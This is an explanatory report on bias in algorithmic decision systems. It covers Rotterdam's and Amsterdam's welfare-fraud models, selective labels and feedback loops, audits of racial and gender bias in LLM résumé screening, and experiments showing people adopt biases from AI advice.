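Longer use of AI may also weaken doctors' own skills. Medical Economics reports signs that endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies became less skilled at working without it. Experiments with only ten photographs or six written cases are too short to detect this. Doctors who lose practice at making their own diagnoses may also find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong.

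## Welfare-fraud scores learned from past investigations

A welfare office finds out whether someone has broken the rules only if it investigates them, and it investigates few people. A model trained on its records therefore learns partly from officials' choices about whom to investigate. The researchers who tested doctors didn't have this problem, because they knew the right diagnosis for every case and could count every mistake.

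Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial, so a model that predicts missed court dates has no label for that defendant. Rotterdam and Amsterdam had the same problem when they built models to decide whom to investigate, and both cities let journalists examine the results.

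### Equal fraud, unequal records

In this invented example, two groups each have 1,000 welfare recipients, 100 of whom break the rules. The city investigates 400 randomly chosen people from group A but only 100 people from group B. The table shows what the city finds if it also picks group B's 100 at random, and if it picks them by following up neighbours' tips, 30% of which are right.

| | Group A | Group B, random choice | Group B, tips |
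|---|---|---|---|
| People who break the rules | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People investigated | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Cases found | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Cases found per person on welfare | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Cases found per person investigated | 10% | 10% | 30% |

If the developers treat everyone without a recorded case as honest, group A looks riskier than group B, and four times as risky when the city chooses whom to investigate at random. If they train the model only on people the city investigated, the result is right when the city chooses at random, but group B looks three times as risky as group A when the city follows tips. So the same records can make either group look riskier, depending on how the developers prepare them.

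Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the people it under-represents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that such corrections often fail with selective labels, even if the records contain everything the officials knew. Weighting needs at least a few examples of each kind of person, and officials may never have investigated some kinds.

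It is harder still if officials acted on something they did not record, such as a claimant's nervous manner. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates of a model's accuracy and fairness only by assuming that neither problem is present. When officials used information the model lacks, the paper can give only a range, and only for certain measures of error.

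### Rotterdam's risk score

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Investigators could demand bank statements or search a home for signs of an undeclared partner. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people with high scores lost their benefits.

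Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the magazine WIRED in 2023. The city handed over the model and its code, and accidentally disclosed the training data in a file of charts. According to PS News (2023), the data covered 12,707 past investigations, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label also covered honest mistakes.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' impressions of people's attitude and appearance. To isolate the effect of one input, the reporters scored copies of the dataset that differed only in that input. When they set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. It flagged a profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as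 a profile with the opposite characteristics.

Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of 1.7, but changing only the input for children, so that everyone had one child, produced a factor of just 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship, and would have remained if the input for children had been deleted.

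Age affected the model's scores most, and younger people scored higher. Its training data included only 52 people under 27, but a representative sample as large as the whole dataset would have had about 880. The model had few examples of the group it scored highest, just as the image collections had few examples of dark skin.

These score differences do not show how often the model was wrong about each group. The city withheld the fraud labels, so the reporters could not check whether investigators cleared flagged women more often than flagged men. Younger people may also have broken the rules more often.

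The training data gives a stronger reason for doubt. About half the people in it had a fraud label, compared with around 21% of people the city had investigated at random. Those not chosen at random were selected through anonymous tips, the model's own rankings and "theme investigations", which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. As in the invented example, a group that officials investigated mainly through accurate tips would look more dishonest than it was. Lighthouse Reports considers such distortions very likely but could not establish which groups they affected.

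The model was also only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud, according to the city's own evaluation. If random checks find 21 cases per 100 people, this suggests the model would find about 32, so roughly two-thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

*Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that low literacy could stand in for a protected characteristic and found too few safeguards against biased results. The city accepted all six recommendations. Rotterdam had changed the model's inputs four times without removing the bias, and it suspended the model that year. The model's code already contained a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

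The municipality of Rotterdam cites a May 2024 follow-up audit in a proposal for a set of political values to govern its algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). That audit was considerably milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2*.

### How records can confirm a bad choice

Rotterdam retrained its model every year, partly on investigations that the model had prompted. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the effects of this kind of loop when software sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime.

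The model has one officer, two neighbourhoods, and an urn of red and black balls that stands for the crime records. Each day someone draws a ball. If it is red, the officer goes to neighbourhood A, and if it is black, to neighbourhood B. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The officer records no crimes in the other neighbourhood that day.

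Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next ball added is black is

0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being black. The chance is 62.3% when black balls make up 60% of the urn, and 90.8% when they make up 90%. It is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that the share approaches 100%, so the officer ends up going only to B because of a difference of one percentage point.

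If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, new balls arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so the urn has no tendency to return to an even split. The colour shares it settles at depend on the starting balls and on luck. If it starts with one ball of each colour, each colour's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

The proposed correction discards some of the records from places the officer visits often. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each, the officer would record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine of each.

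If red balls make up a share a of the urn and black balls a share b, the chance of adding a red ball becomes a × λ_A × b and the chance of adding a black one becomes b × λ_B × a, where λ_A and λ_B are the two neighbourhoods' crime rates. The shares cancel in the ratio of the two chances, so the balls accumulate in proportion to the crime rates. Survey statisticians get a similar result by keeping every record and giving less weight to those from places they sample heavily.

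Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. It received all of them under the uncorrected urn model, but close to the right share under the corrected one. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program whose predictions varied wildly from run to run. Filtering its records in the same way brought the predictions close to the true ratio, though they remained noisy.

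The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more aggressively in A, or record as a crime there what they would ignore in B, the correction will preserve that bias. It also requires officers to make some visits to both places. Rotterdam's ranking was stricter than the urn in this respect, because a person with a low score could be selected only by a route other than the model.

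Random checks provide such a route. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) argue that an insurer that investigates only the highest-scoring claims may never learn the true risks, however many it investigates. They propose choosing claims partly at random. Rotterdam did carry out random checks, but it mixed the results with those from its other methods when it trained the model.

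### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national childcare benefits scandal came to light. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. MIT Technology Review investigated Smart Check with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center also published the magazine's story as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

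Smart Check screened new welfare applications. Caseworkers normally decided which to send to investigators, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged.

It took many precautions. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score, and limited the model to 15 inputs, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted the firm Deloitte. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, staff received training and instructions to guard against automation bias, and people made every final decision.

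The labels had the same weakness as Rotterdam's. They came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city acknowledged that staff could interpret the label differently.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

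| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing to warrant a flag. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

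The figures also imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data were labelled investigation-worthy, compared with about 60% of the non-Dutch. The labels don't show whether non-Dutch applicants really made more errors, perhaps because the forms were in a second language, or whether officials selected and judged them differently.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

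### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Suppose the data has 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, and the remaining Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, both groups appear to have a rate of 50%. This removes a false difference if the gap came from unequal scrutiny, but otherwise it hides a real difference. It also adds no information about people who were never investigated.

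After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. It also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged the same two groups more often in the earlier test.

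Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more applications than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing those that needed investigation. The research platform openresearch.amsterdam, which describes the city's evaluation, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts also differ on whether a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states in its analysis that the model had fully replaced caseworkers, so the city could not compare the two directly.

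Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced needless investigations, but the low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance could explain some of the change. Suppose that half the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten. With a 22% difference, it would have wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, even if the model treated both sexes equally. The pilot was therefore probably too small to show whether the model treated men and women differently.

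The city needed to be sure that the algorithm did not discriminate, but Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule this out. He wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, saying that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

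### Whether the data or the aim was at fault

In asking for more time, De Koning assumed that better testing and adjustment could make Smart Check fair. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no adjustment would make it fair, because a model balanced by nationality might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also objected to judging people by data on past behaviour, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

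The Participation Council, a city advisory body of claimants and their advocates, had called on the city to end the project in March 2022. Its criticism led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but the council still considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If that figure is right and the city investigates 7% of applicants, at least four in every seven people investigated will not have committed fraud, even with a perfect model.

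The trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked Rotterdam's city council to stop profiling claimants until it was clear whether this could be lawful, and to help claimants with their paperwork instead. According to a government answer published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the city said the model estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect fraud itself. The city also argued that finding errors early spares people larger repayments later. According to a council document from Gemeente Rotterdam, the interviews were also meant to find out whether people needed support.

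How the label is defined matters to both sides. Rotterdam's random checks found some breach in 21% of cases, while Amsterdam's critics put fraud at 3%. Rotterdam's figure covers existing claimants and Amsterdam's covers new applications, but Rotterdam's also includes honest mistakes. More random checks would produce a fairer record of who makes errors, but that record would not show who was dishonest or justify treating someone who misread a form as a suspect.

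*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) takes a position between the two. It gives the advice of an independent committee that Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, convened to study the Rotterdam case. The committee would allow profiling under strict conditions, and would allow more of it if the purpose were to help people correct mistakes. A wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an interrogation. The committee also wanted cities to combine profiling with random samples to break feedback loops.

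It rejected gender, postcode, low literacy and caseworkers' impressions as inputs but accepted age, the input that had mattered most in Rotterdam. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which also wanted to protect claimants, had called using age discriminatory.

Courts have left much of this dispute open. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that the ruling was limited to the circumstances of that case and offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general. South Africa's High Court later ruled that an automated system for vetting relief grant applicants was unconstitutional. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who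 gets a social grant* (2026), the government has appealed, and the case awaits a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. That system checked whether applicants were eligible, so even a final ruling may not settle how governments can use scores learned from past investigations.

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own tests had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

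## Résumé screening and the recruiters who follow it

An employer that wants a model to find good workers knows how well people do the job only if it has hired them. Every company has records of whom it hired, so the easiest substitute for "a good hire" is "someone like the people we hired". A model trained on those records also learns any prejudice in the managers' choices.

Amazon built a résumé-screening tool but abandoned it because it discriminated against women, as Wilson and Caliskan recount in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). The tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, according to the 2018 Reuters report that made the case public.

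A company that screens applicants with a large language model sets the model's task when it chooses what to ask. One employer may ask which résumés best match the job advert, another whether to interview a particular applicant, and a third what salary to offer. Researchers have asked language models all of these questions, using résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the answers don't always favour the same group.

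### Three million comparisons with different names

Wilson and Caliskan, of the University of Washington, tested the first kind of question. They used three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, a language model. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then compares each résumé r with the job description d by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

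sim(r, d) = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

Suppose the lists had only two numbers and the job description was (0.6, 0.8). A résumé at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, and one at (1, 0) would score 0.6. The employer would read the résumés with the highest scores.

The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including engineers, accountants and schoolteachers. They gave each résumé a first name associated with Black or White men or women and the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person. They made more than three million comparisons and kept the top 10% of résumés for each job. For each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, they tested whether one group appeared in the top 10% significantly more often than the other.

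| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

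These percentages are shares of tests, so 85% does not mean that a White applicant had an 85% chance of beating a Black one. A small significant difference also counts as much as a large one. Still, the pattern among men is stark, and an audit by sex alone would have missed it, because it would have shown only that men did better than women overall.

The preference for White names depended on how the researchers chose the names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When the researchers used White names that were only as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with 51.9% of tests favouring Black names and 22.2% favouring White ones. Much of the original preference may therefore have been for more common names. A Black applicant with an unusual name could still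 be at a disadvantage, but two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which names they used.

The scores were also a weak measure of merit. Résumés scored higher against job descriptions from their own occupation than against others, so the models could distinguish between occupations, but the study did not test whether they could distinguish good candidates from bad ones within an occupation.

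### Newer models often lean the other way

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 chat models in the role of a hiring manager. Each model read one applicant's profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The study used 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of profiles for each advert. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. A similar test compared men with women.

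GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave the same answer for both applicants in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. Its answer was yes for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave White applicants an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a correction for the number of tests. The other six showed weaker evidence of a gap or none. The table gives both gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

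| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies first trained their models to avoid the prejudices in their source text, overcorrected, and then came closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, but the researchers did not test any training method, and their comparison includes only one model from before the overcorrection.

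Other audits make this account harder to accept for sex bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also describes JobFair, a test of ten models on real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. JobFair found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the same model favoured men. The model's age cannot explain this disagreement, because both teams tested GPT-3.5, although they may have used different versions.

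### How the question and the setting change the result

The wording of the question can reverse a model's preference within one experiment. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models 120 résumés under different names and asked separately how qualified each person was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar, and the largest in any industry was 11 cents. An employer that checked only the interview decisions of such a model would conclude that it favoured women and miss the lower pay.

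In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found that models estimated lower salaries for women. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

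Besides changing the names, the researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", because people often write about them this way. To separate the two influences, they gave both sexes the same descriptions on 300 résumés. The name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models for the ordinary role, but in only one of four for the senior role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so deleting names from résumés would leave part of the gap in place.

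Employers often try to prevent bias by telling the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that this works in simple tests but can fail in realistic ones. They gave résumés and one of four such instructions to models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no difference between groups. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.

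Removing the names did not solve this problem either. Models still inferred race from membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. When Karvonen and Marks asked for reasons, the models gave ones that sounded neutral, so a recruiter who read them would not have found the bias.

Their own remedy changes the model's internal numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about, say, Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference as the direction in which the model represents race. If u is that direction (scaled to length 1), v is the model's internal state for a new résumé and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the program replaces v with

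v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If texts about one group average 3 on this measure and texts about the other average 1, every résumé gets a 2. The models then have much less information about race to act on. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, usually below 1, with little loss of general ability. But it requires access to the inside of the model, which an employer that rents one over the internet usually doesn't have.

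The wording of a job advert can matter as well as the instruction given to the model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers of different races and rate their interest in adverts out of ten. When the wording hinted that some people were unwelcome, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black characters, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Sex made almost no difference within any racial group.

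Most name tests compare one group with another, so they cannot show whether having a name helps or hurts an applicant. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a man's or woman's name than with no name, while one Claude model scored a well-qualified résumé higher with either. If only some applicants remove their names, such differences could decide who gets an interview, even if the model treats all named groups alike.

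### People who screen with biased advice

Many employers rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024, according to a Resume Builder figure cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The paper's experiment varied the software's advice while keeping the quality of the résumés the same, to test whether human review protects applicants.

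The researchers got usable data from 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person screened applicants for either high-status jobs, which paid $110,000 to $135,000, or low-status jobs, which paid $30,000 to $35,000. The jobs covered 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified men with equally good work histories, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Their names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

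Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, in random order, they saw advice that was balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The advice was simulated, but the moderate level copied the preferences of the three embedding models from the 2024 test. Some participants saw this bias reversed to favour the non-White candidates. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Because participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, their picks always had a majority of one race. The table shows how often that majority was White.

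| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | Equal | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate, for non-White candidates | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe, for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

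Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, the participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the advice was severely biased, they resisted it slightly, departing from it in about 10% to 15% of cases.

Every majority was two to one, so a 90% rate of White majorities does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were White. For high-status jobs, that rate implies that each qualified White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each qualified non-White candidate about a 55% chance. Without AI, candidates in both groups had about a 75% chance.

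The study's design made the AI's advice easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's recommendation to break the tie. Unlike the clinicians misled by biased diagnostic models, they had no errors to catch. They also saw only one round at each level of bias, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who works through hundreds of recommendations might notice one, but real shortlists also contain many applicants who are hard to tell apart, and a small influence on each of those decisions would add up.

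Doubting the AI protected participants only partly from its bias. Those who said its recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by just 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype of White people in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, but by 49.3% when it ran against that stereotype. Perhaps they recognised the familiar prejudice and were not looking for the reverse.

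### A test of unconscious associations

As a possible remedy for bias, some participants took an implicit-association test before they screened anyone, while others took it afterwards. The test measures whether people sort words and pictures into categories faster when, for example, White faces and high-status words share a key. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

People who took the test first made less stereotyped choices. For high-status jobs, their preference was 13.0% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. For low-status jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower. The overall relation between task order and job status was statistically significant (P = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was.

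Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI. Their result supports this less than it seems to, because the significant effect concerned the type of job, not the type of advice. The test may have changed whom people preferred in general without making them less likely to follow the AI. People's test scores also didn't help predict their choices, so a reminder about stereotypes might have worked just as well.

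### Discrimination without the software

Judging whether AI makes hiring less fair requires knowing how fair it was before. Economists measure this by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in a name or another sign of identity. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago, and applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Keita and colleagues report that Black-sounding names lowered the chance of contact in that study by 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points within employers and occupations. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that ethnic discrimination was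 widespread and had changed little over time.

GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is therefore about the size of the human one, and most later models have gaps that are no larger but in the opposite direction. However, percentage points can mislead. In the 2004 experiment, a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks because only about 6.5% of applications with Black names got one. If a model accepted 60% of one group and 63.2% of the other, the same gap would mean only about 5% more acceptances.

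The comparison with employers who use no AI is also imperfect, because researchers who send fictitious applications can see that a company didn't call back, but not whether a person or a program rejected the applicant. Large companies now commonly use some software in hiring, so this doubt applies less to the 2004 result than to the later ones.

A model may also spread its bias differently than people do. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply to a company with a fairer one. If many companies use the same software, that applicant may face the same bias at each one, even if the average gap is no bigger than before.

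The participants in the Washington experiment, unlike the employers in the field experiments, did not discriminate when they worked without AI. They may have been fairer than employers, or they may have guessed that someone was watching for prejudice. Because their choices were already equal, biased advice could only make them less so. If recruiters already favoured White applicants, advice that favoured Black applicants might narrow the gap, though it would do so by treating individuals unequally.

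### What is known about working recruiters

Few participants were likely to have been hiring professionals. The largest group (39.2%) said they had a little experience of hiring or managing staff. Experience did not help to predict who followed the AI, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and someone who has hired a few people differs from a recruiter who does it every day and answers for the results. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters at work.

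Some earlier studies found that people amplify a tool's bias, and others found that they correct it. One of these studies looked at hiring in a large company with many sites. Research on recruiters has linked their trust in AI advice to extraversion and self-confidence, but the advice in that research was unbiased. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, where 260 people chose between applicants with German and Turkish names, participants relied less on the AI once they noticed that it was biased. So people can resist biased advice under some conditions, but nobody has established how often working recruiters do.

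In a Brookings commentary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the Washington researchers argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough, because people cannot reliably find and correct a bias that has already influenced them. Their experiment supports this for quick choices between equal candidates. It did not test reviewers who see the software's selection rates for each group, which would reveal a pattern that is not visible in any single shortlist.

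### Lawsuits and delayed rules

US courts have yet to decide who is responsible when screening software discriminates. The leading case is against Workday, a California company. Virtually all of the 500 largest US companies use its software, according to Gao and colleagues. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm rejected him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

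In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). Gao and colleagues describe them as class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd", since it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

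New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The results of such an audit could depend heavily on its design, since the name tests show that the choice of names, the question and the details about the employer can each change which group a model appears to favour.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so it must be checked before it goes on the market and monitored afterwards. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment dated 8 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in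 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of that update, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

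## Experiments in which people pick up a bias from AI and pass it on

The participants who screened résumés with biased advice never did a later round without AI, so the experiment could not show whether their own preferences had changed. Psychologists in London and Bilbao have tested for such a change in other tasks by recording what people decide before they see the AI's answer or after they stop using the AI. In both places, people took on some of the AI's bias. They may pass it on to a new model if they later label data for it.

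### A slight bias in judging faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in all. In the main one, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs, so they knew the right answers. Exactly half the sets were more sad.

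The researchers trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. Then 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. For each of 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The table includes only their first answer for each set, given before they saw the classifier's.

| | Sets judged "more sad" (correct share: 50%) |
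|---|---|
| First group, alone | 53.1% |
| Classifier trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, alone | 49.9% |
| New group, first 50 sets with the classifier | 50.7% |
| New group, last 50 sets with the classifier | 61.4% |

By the end, the new group was calling about 31 of every 50 sets of faces "more sad", up from 25. They could not have been copying, so they must have learned to see the faces differently or to lean towards "sad" when unsure.

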